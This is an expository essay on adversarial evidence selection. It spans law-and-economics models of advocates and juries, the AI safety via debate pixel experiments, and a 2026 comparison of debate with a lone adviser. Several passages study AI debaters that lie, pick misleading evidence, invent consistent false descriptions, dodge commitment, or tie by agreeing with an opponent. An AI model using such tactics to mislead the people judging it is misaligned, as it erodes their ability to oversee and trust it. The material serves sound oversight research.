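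In a simple contest, two parties dispute $100, and the jury gives each a share equal to its share of the items of evidence presented. The parties search by drawing items at $1 each, and 60% of items favour the honest party. A favourable item therefore costs the honest party $1.67 on average and the dishonest party $2.50. Each keeps searching until another favourable item would cost more than it would add to that party's award.

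Both parties stop searching when the honest party has 14.4 items and the dishonest party has 9.6, on average. Another item is then worth $1.67 to the honest party and $2.50 to the dishonest party, which is what each pays to find one. It is worth more to the dishonest party because that party has fewer items, so each one changes the proportions more. The jury sees a 60–40 mix, the same as in the pool.

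When both parties have searched equally, with 24 draws each, they find favourable items in proportion to how many there are to find, so a naive jury gets the right answer. Among the law students, the mix of evidence shifted because the weaker side searched more than its opponent.

The jury's initial bias can cancel out in the same way. Suppose it starts as though it had already seen five items for the dishonest party. That party then produces only 4.6 items of its own, and the jury still ends at 60–40. But if the initial bias is worth 12 items, the dishonest party does best by producing nothing. The honest party stops at about 15 items, and the jury ends at about 55–45.

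Farmer and Pecorino (2000) examine this limit in *Does jury bias matter?* and find that when the parties can choose whether to go to court, strong jury bias worsens the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants contest. They also find that a different form of bias generally does affect the outcome. In the contest above, for example, a jury that gave the honest party's items half their proper weight would award that party only 43% of the money.

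An unbiased jury would give the same 43% if the dishonest party could search at half the cost, or had twice as much to gain from each percentage point, as a company might if it expected many similar lawsuits. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), Hirshleifer and Osborne likewise model success in a lawsuit as depending on both the true degree of fault and each side's effort. A zero-sum debate makes the stakes equal by design, but the two sides' search costs can still differ.

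One or both parties may also present no evidence. In a model by Emons and Fluet (2009), where parties can misrepresent evidence at a cost, the two parties never both testify. If the evidence strongly favours one party, only that party testifies, and if the evidence is close to what the arbiter already expected, neither does.

Froeb and Kobayashi's result also requires advocates to give up more to show rarer evidence. In an example from Cao and Sun's *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), they give up space instead of paying search costs. The correct answer is 5, and a fifth of the observations are 9s while the rest are 4s. One advocate wants a high answer and the other a low one, and a naive judge averages what they show. Each advocate has the same number of slots, each tied to a particular observation, and loses the slot for any observation withheld. If both show only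 their favourable observations, about 20% of what the judge sees are 9s, and the judge gets the right average. If the advocates can instead fill all their space with favourable observations, half of what the judge sees are 9s and the average is 6.5.

A judge might also be swayed mainly by each side's best item. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares an adversarial court that relies on the most favourable item from each party with an inquisitorial court that averages a sample. The parties have better information, but the inquisitorial court is neutral, and neither system is always better. The distribution of the evidence can greatly affect which method is more accurate. The midpoint of the highest and lowest measurements is a very accurate estimate if measurements are spread evenly around the truth between two fixed limits, but the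 average is better if they follow a bell curve.

Even when both sides have all the evidence, competition between them can leave a bias. In *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016), the parties offer rival interpretations of evidence that everyone can see. If the court can always tell which interpretation is more likely, both parties offer the most likely one, since the opponent could beat any other. If the court sometimes errs, each party shades its interpretation in its own favour, and the resulting bias helps the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. The bias disappears as evidence accumulates or as the court gets better at comparing interpretations.

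### Paying advocates to look

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) make a different case for rivalry, arguing that two paid advocates may search for evidence when one neutral investigator wouldn't.

Suppose a town council can cut, raise or keep a speed limit. It will cut the limit if it sees evidence only for cutting, raise it if it sees evidence only for raising, and keep it if it sees evidence for both or neither. The council can't verify how hard anyone has searched, so it pays searchers according to its decision. Each of the two searches costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence.

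If the council hires one investigator and pays a bonus whenever the limit changes, a single search gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Doing both searches raises the chance only to 48%, because finding evidence on both sides leaves the limit where it was. The bonus would have to be $12,500 to make the second search worthwhile for the investigator, so the council would expect to pay $6,000 for $2,000 of work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no bonus would be large enough, because the second search would not raise the chance of earning it.

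The council could instead hire two advocates and pay one only if the council cuts the limit and the other only if the council raises it. Each has a 24% chance of finding evidence while the other finds none. A bonus of about $4,170 is therefore enough to cover each advocate's search cost on average, and the council expects to pay $2,000 in total.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the assumptions behind Dewatripont and Tirole's result. Pay depends only on the decision, and nobody can forge or conceal evidence. A search can find evidence for a position only if that position has some merit, so no search turns up misleading evidence. This last assumption can fail in a debate, because a dishonest debater who searches for long enough can find strong but misleading evidence, even though probability theory limits how often such evidence occurs. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore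 explain how to get both sides investigated, but they don't show that the true side will win.

The neutral investigator's problem also comes from how the investigator is paid. An investigator who simply wants the right answer has a reason to do both searches. The law students who served the court bought about 19 to 24 facts on average, although each purchase used up points and they earned nothing from the verdict. They were following instructions in a short experiment, so this is weak evidence about professionals, but it suggests that neutral people don't always need a bonus to search.

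Later models also support using advocates. *Partisan Advocates* lets the employer pay for information as well as for decisions, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue on opposite sides. In *The Inquisitor Judge's Trilemma*, Nakao and Tsumagari (2012) argue that a judge who must gather evidence of both guilt and innocence faces conflicting incentives, because a reward that improves the judge's performance at one task can worsen it at another.

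### When an opponent weakens the search

Beniers and colleagues show that Dewatripont and Tirole's scheme becomes more expensive when evidence can arrive at different times. Suppose the speed-limit advocates have two rounds to search, and the advocate for cutting the limit finds evidence in the first. The other advocate can now at best keep the limit as it is, which pays nothing, so that advocate stops searching. The council may never hear the case for raising the limit.

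To prevent this, the council must also pay the advocates when it keeps the limit. The amounts can be large, because a failed first search makes success in the second less likely. If each position has a 50% chance of having merit, and a search finds existing evidence 80% of the time, the first search has a 40% chance of success, but after a failure the second has only a 13% chance. Under Beniers and colleagues' formulas, the council must then pay each advocate $7,500 if the limit stays the same and $15,000 for an outright win. Each advocate can expect to earn about $5,900 more than the searching costs. The council can spend less by having the advocates search in turn and setting the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first has found, but this leads to a slower decision or less searching.

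The advocate who falls behind here gives up, whereas the law students who were behind searched harder. The rewards may explain the difference, since a student who found more facts could still win the whole case, while the advocate could only reach a draw, which paid nothing. A debate in which the judge must name a winner is closer to the students' situation.

Having an opponent can also make a side search less, even before anyone has found anything. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study experts who choose whether to buy information that they can then reveal or hide. When one expert acquires more information, the others have less reason to acquire any. If an expert skips the search and misses favourable evidence, the other experts' findings will still tend to move the decision maker the same way. A decision maker may therefore do better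 with one biased expert than with two, even if the second has the opposite bias. The result assumes that experts gain steadily as the decision maker's belief moves their way, unlike in a debate where only winning counts.

In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), the same economists find a similar problem with showing evidence that a party already has. Suppose a party's private evidence makes its claim 70% likely, but a judge who hears nothing from that party would put the claim at 60%. Showing the evidence costs the party the equivalent of eight percentage points of the judge's belief. If it is the only party, it shows the evidence, because doing so raises the judge's belief by ten points.

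Adding an opponent with independent evidence can make the first party withhold its own. If the party stays silent, the judge starts at 60%. The party thinks its claim is 70% likely to be true, so it expects the opponent's evidence to move the judge towards 70% on average, perhaps to 64%. If the party shows its evidence, the judge starts at 70% and the party expects no further change on average. Showing the evidence now gains only six points and costs eight, so the party stays silent. The judge gains the opponent's evidence but loses some of the first party's, and Kartik and colleagues find cases where the judge ends up worse off overall. They say this qualifies the argument that adversarial procedure brings out more information.

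The effect reverses if hiding evidence costs more than showing it, for instance because a party caught hiding it can be fined. An additional source then makes the others reveal more, so the judge always benefits. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

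## Pixel experiments comparing opposed selection with random selection

After each side has found its evidence, it must choose what to show. Researchers have studied that choice separately, using pictures. Both debaters see the whole picture, so neither has to search for evidence, and the judge sees only a few pixels that they pick. A debater can't fake a pixel but can pick misleading ones. The same judge can also look at randomly chosen pixels, which allows a direct comparison of random selection with opposed selection, where one debater picks pixels to support the true answer and the other picks pixels to support a false one.

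### The handwritten-digit game

Irving and colleagues ran the first version in 2018 with MNIST, a standard collection of small white-on-black pictures of handwritten digits. They first trained the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from six non-black pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A second judge, trained on four pixels, reached 48.2%. Neither judge was trained further during the debates, so both were selection-naive, meaning that they treated every set of pixels as if it had been picked at random.

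The game had four steps:

1. Both debaters see the picture. One must defend the true digit and the other a false one.
2. Each states its digit.
3. They take turns revealing one non-black pixel, until the judge has six (or four).
4. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

The debaters were search programs that did no learning. Before each move, the program tried 10,000 continuations of the game, mostly from promising moves, and checked how the judge would score the final pixels in each. It then played the move it had tried most often. Unlike a lawyer facing a jury, debaters like these can check how the judge will react to any set of pixels.

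The dishonest debater could also pick the most promising lie, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and gave the dishonest side the picture if that side won any of the games. This makes the comparison with random pixels fair, even though the judge chooses between two digits in a debate and among ten when shown random pixels. If all nine games used the same random pixels, the true digit would win them all exactly when it had the highest score of the ten, which is also when the judge would name it correctly.

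In a second version, without precommitment, the dishonest debater doesn't name a digit and wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit. The table gives judge accuracy for both versions.

| Pixels | First to move | Random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Honest debater | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
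| 6 | Average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | Honest debater | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

Opposed selection beat random selection in every version. The smallest gain came with four pixels, no precommitment and the honest debater moving first, where accuracy was 51.0%, less than three points above random selection. The search results depend partly on luck, so taking the best of nine favours the liar. Irving and colleagues corrected for this in the precommitment figures by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the six-pixel figure is 87.7% instead of 88.9%.

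The judge does better when a liar and an honest debater each pick half the pixels than when the pixels are random. An example in Irving and colleagues' announcement helps explain why. The picture shows a 5, and Alice claims that it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge correctly picks 5. Six random pixels might easily have missed that corner.

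The honest debater's pixels therefore come from the strongest evidence for the truth, and the dishonest debater's from the strongest evidence for the lie. When the two claims are mirror images, strong evidence is more common for the true one, so the honest debater's best three pixels should usually outweigh the dishonest debater's. Claims about digits aren't exact mirror images, but the results fit this account.

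### Making the liar choose first

Precommitment raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points with six pixels and by 25.5 with four. With four pixels, switching from random pixels to debate without precommitment raised accuracy by only 11.5 points.

If Alice doesn't have to name a digit, Bob has to rule out nine wrong digits with three pixels. His pixels in the top right corner count against a 6, but they might suit a 3, so Alice can start revealing pixels that a 5 and a 3 share. Once she has committed to 6, he needs to rule out only that digit. Her commitment helps him most when he has few pixels, which fits the larger gain in the four-pixel game. Irving and colleagues draw the same lesson for debates in words, which can be short because stating the claim in advance reduces the number of arguments they have to cover.

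The 88.9% accuracy already accounts for a liar who looks through the evidence before choosing a falsehood, because Alice wins if any of her nine possible lies would succeed.

Moving second also helped. Irving and colleagues explain that if the first player had a winning strategy, the second could copy it and ignore the opponent's previous move. The second player also reveals the last pixel, so the opponent cannot respond to it. Without precommitment, the honest debater gained 17.4 points from moving second in the four-pixel game and 14.1 in the six-pixel game. With precommitment, the gain was about three points in both games. The last move probably helps a liar most when it hasn't committed to a digit, because it can look at the revealed pixels and argue for whichever wrong digit is closest to winning.

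### Lies that only a blank space could refute

With random pixels, the judge's mistakes had no obvious pattern. In the debates, the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

Irving and colleagues think this probably comes from the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, so most white pixels in a 5 also fit an 8. But a 5 has gaps where an 8 has strokes. An honest debater could have refuted the 8 by revealing a black pixel in one of those gaps if the rules had allowed it.

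The same difficulty can arise wherever a false story contains everything in the true one and adds something. Suppose three people met to discuss a contract, and a dishonest debater claims that a fourth person was in the room. Every record of what the three said fits both versions. The honest debater needs evidence that nobody else was there, such as a sign-in sheet with only three names, and will struggle to refute the claim if the judge accepts only records of what people said and did.

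### Cat or dog

The pixel experiments involve no verbal arguments, so Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate in words. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one of them has to lie about which animal it is. Both can say whatever they like and draw rectangles to show the judge where things are. Each may reveal only one pixel during the debate, and cannot fake it.

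The limit of one revealed pixel is less severe than it seems, because Alice can describe many pixels without revealing any of them. If she describes a pixel's colour falsely, Bob can reveal that pixel and win, so when he leaves a description alone he has in effect accepted it.

In the paper's example, Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob says the animal is a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument continues until they disagree about the colour of one pixel and Bob has no plausible reply. Alice then reveals that pixel.

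In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player tended to win, though the announcement doesn't give the number of games or wins. It says the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fairer to the liar, because inventing a detailed lie takes effort. Other people who tried the game noticed the same thing. An honest player can point to the eyes, nose and ears at once, while a liar has to check each invented detail against all the others.

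That handicap may not last. A liar with a real photograph of the opposite animal in a similar pose could just describe it. A very capable AI system might also invent a consistent picture as quickly as it could describe the real one. The cat-or-dog results are therefore weak evidence that lying would remain difficult for such a system.

Another problem is that debaters can agree about a pixel and disagree about what it means. They may both accept that a spot is dark, while one calls it the nose and the other calls it dark fur on the chest, so revealing the pixel doesn't settle the dispute. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but one pale pixel could be a whisker or light reflecting off fur. One player won a round partly by knowing that dogs can't have a tortoiseshell coat. A judge who didn't know this would have had to take the player's word for it, and a liar could have made up a similar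 rule just as confidently.

An honest player can respond by giving exact colour values for hundreds of pixels, until the liar has to dispute one or accept a complete description of a cat. This works if the players can make that many statements and the judge can recognise a cat from the description. It helps less with a question such as whether a drug lengthens life, where both sides may accept every measurement and the judge lacks the expertise to interpret them. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that in later experiments at OpenAI, where people debated physics problems in free text, the dishonest debater could often avoid committing to a definite position.

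### The same game with pictures of clothes

A team at the third AI Safety Camp, where small groups try out safety research, rebuilt the digit game and got results close to the originals. They also added a ten-pixel version to the four- and six-pixel ones, varied how far ahead the debaters searched, and repeated the game with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. The honest debater won somewhat less often with clothes than with digits. The team thinks this is because clothes fill more of the picture, so each debater has far more pixels to choose from and the game is harder to search.

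The results also complicate the explanation of why moving second helps. With weak debaters, the second player had a very large advantage, but it mostly disappeared as the search got deeper. The team suspects that the second player's real benefit is having fewer moves left to search, which helps less when the program searches thoroughly. The evidence is tentative because the two strongest settings used 100 pictures each. A win rate measured on 100 pictures can easily be off by ten percentage points, so a moderate advantage could have gone unnoticed.

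The team then used debates to train a new network that could see whole digits but never received the correct labels. The network proposed a digit for each picture and learned that proposal only if it won a debate. The trained network's accuracy was higher than the honest debater's win rate in those debates, probably because the judge's errors partly cancelled out over many pictures.

This experiment used weak debaters to save computing time, and they did about as well as debaters who picked pixels at random. This suggests that much of the network's success came from averaging many noisy verdicts and little of it from skilled opposition.

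### Adding a lone adviser

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels but not with consultancy. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) compares it with both. It divides each picture into a grid of 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. The pictures come from three collections, one of digits, one of clothes and one of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each collection also has a "whitened" version, making six datasets. Whitening removes simple statistical differences between the classes, so that only more complicated patterns distinguish, say, a shirt from a boot.

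Unlike the advisers in earlier consultancy experiments, the adviser here chooses its own answer. It sees the picture, commits to the answer it can most easily persuade the judge to accept, and reveals four cells. In a debate, an opponent picks two of the four cells, and the players either alternate single cells or pick two each. The judge is trained only on random cells and then stays fixed, and a computer finds perfect play by checking every possible game.

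The study measures judge accuracy, which here depends on the judge's own top answer, and selection accuracy, which is how often the adviser commits to the true answer. Selection accuracy is the main measure because someone using a trained system would normally take its answer and skip the debate. The adviser has no incentive to be right, so it picks the true answer only when that is the answer it can best defend.

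The study also varies how strong the advisers are. The strongest adviser reveals the four cells that help its answer most. A weaker one picks at random from a longer list of good options, and the weakest picks at random from all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Since the weakest adviser can't control what the judge will see, it commits to the answer that the judge favours most on average over all those sets.

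For digits, the judge is right 60.6% of the time after seeing one random set of four cells, but averaging its opinion over every such set gives the right answer 93.5% of the time. Most sets favour the truth a little, and the errors differ from one set to the next, so they tend to cancel. The table compares this average with the strongest adviser, alone and in a debate with alternating cells.

| Pictures | Judge, one random set | Average over all sets | Strongest adviser alone | Strongest adviser in a debate |
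|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothes | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothes, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The last three columns give selection accuracy. On all six datasets, the adviser's answers without an opponent became less accurate as it grew stronger, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With 58,905 sets of cells to search, a strong adviser often finds one that makes the judge confident in a wrong answer.

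An opponent makes this much harder. When each player picks two cells, the adviser's pair has to work against all 561 pairs the opponent could add. Debate results therefore stayed roughly level as both players grew stronger, and at full strength debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

But debate barely beat the average, which involves no opponent and no selection of evidence. At full strength, debate was ahead on three datasets and behind on the other three. At its best-performing strength, it was ahead on all six, by at most 2.87 points and by less than one point on four. Even this comparison is biased in debate's favor, because the weakest debaters choose at random and so produce the same average, which means debate's best setting can't score below it.

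The study concludes that the opponent adds little beyond stopping the adviser from exploiting rare sets of cells that fool the judge. An earlier post, *My personal research agenda version 1* (2026), describes the same digit game and cites debate's lead over consultancy, about 95% to 90%, as support for the method. It did not include the 93.5% average, against which debate's lead is less than two points.

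### What the opponent contributed

Debate's advantage over random selection doesn't show that the honest debater's replies to the liar helped the judge. In 2018, debate raised judge accuracy on digits from 59.4% to 88.9%. In the 2026 study, debate raised it from 60.6% to between 88.8% and 89.9%, but the lone adviser raised it to 90.4%, and nobody refuted anything the adviser showed. Someone who can see the whole picture and pick informative cells may be enough to produce the gain.

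This depends on the adviser being free to choose its answer. On plain digits, the truth is usually the easiest answer to convince the judge of. An adviser that had to defend a false digit half the time would presumably leave the judge much less accurate.

On the other five datasets, judge accuracy at full strength was also higher in debate, where the adviser faces an opponent, than in consultancy, by 1.8 to 13.7 points. Most of this advantage disappeared when the adviser was weaker. With each method at its best strength, judge accuracy was higher in consultancy on four of the six datasets, and higher in debate on the other two by at most 1.16 points.

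A stronger opponent made the adviser commit to the truth slightly more often on nearly every dataset, but it also made the judge less accurate, because the opponent picks cells to undermine the adviser's answer even when that answer is right. An adviser that always defended the answer of a network that saw the whole picture could bring the judge's accuracy to 99.2% on digits with just four cells.

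### Judges that learn how the game works

The judges so far had learned only from random cells, a weakness that a strong adviser could exploit. The 2026 study also trained judges on the game itself. At each step, the players picked the best cells they could find against the current judge, which was then trained on the true answer. Over time, the judges learned what cells look like when chosen to persuade them, so they were selection-aware, at least as far as a small network can be.

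Debate no longer had a clear advantage. The table shows selection accuracy for judges that could see the cells and the answers the players had committed to. The debates differed in their scoring rules and in whether players picked cells one at a time or in pairs.

| Pictures | Consultancy | Best debate | Worst debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.4% | 94.1% | 88.3% |
| Clothes, whitened | 75.5% | 76.2% | 65.5% |

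In a separate run with photographs, debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's estimate. Debates where the players picked two cells each did better than those where they alternated cells, but the study has no explanation for this.

The trained judges mostly learned to believe the adviser. This worked because they also learned to trust a claim less when the cells indicated that it was false. Enough lies failed that the adviser usually did best by telling the truth, so the judge could rely on what it said. If honesty is already the adviser's best strategy in consultancy, adding an opponent can correct little.

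To further test whether opposition mattered, the study trained some judges on the same kind of debate but hid which player had revealed which cell. When the judge could see the players' answers, hiding this made little difference. When it couldn't, judges who knew which player had revealed each cell scored about five points higher on digits if the players picked cells in pairs, and more than 11 points higher if they alternated. The judge may have weighed the evidence according to who chose it, or it may have used the information only to work out which digit the adviser was arguing for.

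These experiments also included a case where precommitment backfired. If both players can commit to the same answer before revealing any cells, an opponent that expects to lose will often agree with the adviser. The game is then a tie regardless of which cells the judge sees, so neither player has an incentive to choose them carefully. With judges that couldn't see the answers, accuracy on digits fell to about 58%, slightly below the accuracy with random cells, even though the adviser's own answer was still right 88% to 94% of the time. Judge accuracy returned to between 81% and 88% when the opponent named its answer only after all the cells were visible.

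Debate's original rules allow identical answers too, but the 2018 pixel game avoided the problem by requiring one player to lie.

Training the judge on a slightly different question can also ruin the result. When the judge was trained only to predict whether the adviser's claim was correct, selection accuracy for most versions fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, even though the judge's training error kept falling. If the adviser's claims are usually wrong, a judge can do well at that task by labeling every claim wrong.

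### Small judges and small pictures

Training the judges required the true answer after every game. This is easy to provide for digits, but people want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can look up. Developers could train a judge on questions with known answers and then use it on harder ones, but the pixel experiments don't test whether the judge's skill would carry over.

The judges were also small networks looking at tiny pictures, and a larger network might make better use of an opponent. The players could not explain their evidence, so the 2026 study let them attach a one-bit signal to each cell as a minimal substitute for arguments, with no meaning fixed in advance. The players mostly used the signals to repeat the adviser's answer, which the judge could already see. Judge accuracy changed by about one point at most, usually less.

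The study suggests a reason why arguments might matter more outside pixel games. A judge with unlimited time to think could work out what each piece of evidence implies, so explanations help only a judge who can't. In pixel games the judge has less information than the debaters, but hearing an opponent argue may help mainly when the judge has less ability than they do.

Random cells are also unusually informative. Almost any part of a digit helps identify it, so the judge's average opinion usually favours the correct digit. Random lines from a novel would rarely help readers answer a specific question about the plot, and averaging their guesses over thousands of such lines could even favour a wrong answer. Choosing the evidence well should matter much more for questions like that than for pictures of digits.

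## What a judge can infer from evidence chosen by interested parties

The image judges trained on random pixels made no allowance for who had chosen the pixels they saw. A judge who takes the selection into account can do better. For example, if an advocate has ten measurements and shows only one, the judge can infer that the other nine would have helped the advocate less.

### The highest of ten measurements

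Suppose a judge wants to know how much lead is in a town's water. Ten measurements exist, and each equals the true level plus a random error from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An advocate who wants the judge's estimate to be high sees all ten and shows the judge only the highest, which the advocate can't alter.

On average, the highest of ten such measurements is 1.54 above the truth. A judge who accounts for the selection subtracts 1.54, which leaves an error with a variance of 0.34, compared with 1 for a random measurement. The biased advocate has therefore given this judge better evidence than a random measurement would. A judge who ignores the selection makes no correction and has a mean squared error of 1.54² + 0.34, or about 2.7.

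The highest of the ten readings is more predictable than a random one. It falls below the truth only if all ten do, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, and it is seldom very far above the truth because large errors on a bell curve are rare. It lies between 0.5 and 2.8 above the truth 95% of the time, a range of 2.3, compared with 3.9 for a random reading.

An opponent who wants a low verdict would show the lowest of the same ten measurements, which is on average 1.54 below the truth. The two biases then cancel if the judge takes the midpoint. Even a naive judge's estimate would have an error variance of about 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the average of two random measurements. An aware judge would make the same estimate, and neither judge needs to know that there were ten measurements.

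In this example the truth lies between what the two advocates want, so neither is an honest debater. The last column of the table is for a version in which they debate two answers, 0 and 1, that are equally likely to be true. The debater for 1 shows the highest measurement, and the debater for 0 shows the lowest.

| What the judge sees | Mean squared error | Wrong verdicts when the truth is 0 or 1 |
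|---|---|---|
| One random measurement | 1.00 | 31% |
| Highest of ten, naive judge | 2.71 | 49% |
| Highest of ten, aware judge | 0.34 | 19% |
| Two random measurements | 0.50 | 24% |
| Highest and lowest of ten, either judge | 0.19 | 12% |
| All ten | 0.10 | 6% |

A naive judge who hears only the advocate for 1 picks 1 in 97.5% of cases where the truth is 0. Adding an opposing advocate cuts the naive judge's error rate to 12%, which is lower than an aware judge's error rate with one advocate. On these assumptions, hearing an opponent can make up for a judge's naivety.

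Selection doesn't always hurt a naive judge. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) consider an advocate who picks the better of only two measurements. In the 0-or-1 example, this selection makes the naive judge wrongly pick 1 more often (52% of the time instead of 31%) but wrongly pick 0 less often (10% instead of 31%), and the two changes cancel exactly.

### The shape of the errors

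The aware judge's gain depends on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose instead that the instrument never reads too low and its errors follow an exponential distribution, so that most are small and a few are large. The variance of one error is still 1, but the variance of the highest of ten is 1.55, so an aware judge would now prefer a measurement chosen at random.

Di Tillio and colleagues compare the two kinds of evidence by holding the rate of one type of mistake fixed. Suppose again that the truth is 0 or 1, and that the judge accepts 1 whenever the reading is above a cutoff. For each kind of evidence, the cutoff is chosen so that the judge is wrong 31% of the time when the truth is 0. With bell-curve errors, when the truth is 1, the judge is wrong 31% of the time after a random reading and only 9% of the time after the highest of ten. With exponential errors, the judge is wrong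 16% of the time after a random reading and 35% of the time after the highest of ten when the truth is 1.

They also give an exact condition for whether an aware judge who sees one item gains or loses when the advocate has a larger pool to choose from. It depends on the curve of ln(−ln F(x)) against x, where F(x) is the chance that a single error is below x. The judge gains if the curve bends downward throughout and loses if it bends upward throughout.

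A straight line is the neutral case, and it belongs to the Gumbel distribution, F(x) = exp(−exp(−x)). The highest of ten errors is below x only if all ten are, so its distribution is F(x) multiplied by itself ten times:

F(x)¹⁰ = exp(−10 × exp(−x)) = F(x − ln 10)

This is the original distribution moved up by ln 10, or 2.3. An aware judge subtracts 2.3 and is exactly as well informed as after a random measurement.

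Roughly, selection helps when large errors become rare faster than they do in the Gumbel distribution. This is true of normal errors and of logistic errors, which look similar but have slightly fatter tails, but not of exponential errors. The condition for several items is stricter but gives the same answer for all of these examples.

If the errors are normal, the variance of the highest reading shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, so that reading eventually reveals the truth almost perfectly. If they are logistic, the variance never falls by more than half. If they are exponential, it rises from 1 towards 1.64.

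Selecting the highest reading and selecting the lowest can't both harm an aware judge. Di Tillio and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment. Someone draws two measurements, tosses a coin, and shows the judge the higher or the lower one without saying which. This is the same as showing a random measurement. Telling the judge which one it is can't make the judge worse off, so at least one of the two selections must be no worse than a random measurement. With exponential errors, the highest of ten readings has a variance of 1.55 and the lowest only 0.01, so an aware judge who sees both can rely almost entirely on the advocate who reports the lowest.

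Opponents can also select evidence by removing some of it. In common-law jury trials, each side's lawyers may reject some jurors without giving a reason. Di Tillio and colleagues imagine a judge who follows the opinion of the one juror left in the middle after each side has struck out those it likes least. If there are nine candidates with independent, normally distributed errors and each side strikes four, the remaining juror's error variance is about 0.17, compared with 1 for a random juror. No error distribution makes the random juror more informative for every possible decision, though under some distributions neither juror is more informative for every decision.

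### When opposing biases don't cancel

A naive judge relies on the two advocates' biases being equal and opposite. With exponential errors they are unequal, because the high advocate can find readings far above the truth while the low advocate can find only readings close to it. A naive judge who takes the midpoint and corrects only for the average error of 1 has a mean squared error of 0.66, compared with 0.5 from two random measurements.

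The same problem arises in Cao and Sun's example of 9s and 4s. The true mean is 5, but the judge arrives at 6.5 if the advocates show as many 9s as 4s. Everything the judge sees is genuine and both sides get equal time, but the rare 9s count as much as the common 4s.

Their remedy is to fix each observation's weight in advance and cancel that weight if the owner withholds the observation. This brings the average back to 5. Neither advocate can improve on this, because a 4 from the high advocate would lower the average and a 9 from the low advocate would raise it.

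This works because deviations above a mean always balance deviations below it. Here a fifth of the observations are 4 above the mean and four fifths are 1 below, and 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. So when both advocates draw from the same population, a naive judge who gives each side equal total weight and averages what they show approaches the right answer as the pools grow, however lopsided the population is.

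The rule that unused weight disappears is essential. If advocates could move the weight of withheld items onto the items they show, each would do best to show only the most extreme item. With possible values from 0 to 10 and large pools on both sides, the high advocate would show something close to 10 and the low advocate something close to 0. The judge would settle near 5 whatever the truth was. Cao and Sun find that even a small amount of reassignment makes advocates withhold some moderately helpful evidence, because its weight helps them more when moved to other items.

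Equal weights can also be wrong if the two sides' evidence differs in quality. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, the truth is 4, the high advocate's estimates spread up to 2.25 on either side of it, and the low advocate's spread up to 1. Equal weights lead the judge to 4.3. The high advocate should get about 31% of the weight. But whoever sets the weights may not know which side has the noisier evidence, which in this example depends on the truth.

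Even when the remedy removes the bias, the judge loses precision because some evidence stays hidden. With large pools, equal weights and a common population, the variance of the judge's error grows by an amount proportional to the variance of the distance between an observation and the truth. Cao and Sun calculate that, for evidence uniformly distributed around the truth, the variance of the error is 25% higher than it would be if the judge saw everything. The same formula gives 36% for a normal distribution. To make up the loss, the judge would need the same percentage more observations.

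The scheme also needs an enforcer, which Cao and Sun imagine as a panel that registers every study before anyone knows its result and stops the owners from splitting one study into several entries. This is perhaps realistic for clinical trials, but it is much harder to do for evidence that a debater finds in the middle of an argument.

### What silence reveals

So far, either the advocates have had to show a fixed number of items or the judge has ignored what they left out. When an advocate is free to show more, the judge can also treat an omission as evidence.

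Suppose an adviser knows a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can either prove to the judge what it is or stay silent. The adviser wants the judge to guess high.

1. If silence told the judge nothing, the judge would guess 3. An adviser with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing it.
2. Silence then means 1, 2 or 3, and the judge guesses 2. An adviser with a 3 now shows it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, and the judge guesses 1.5. An adviser with a 2 now shows it.
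4. Only an adviser with a 1 has no reason to speak, so silence means 1.

A biased adviser reveals everything, even when no rule requires it, because a sceptical judge assumes the worst about anything the adviser leaves out. Economists call this unravelling and usually credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published it in 1981.

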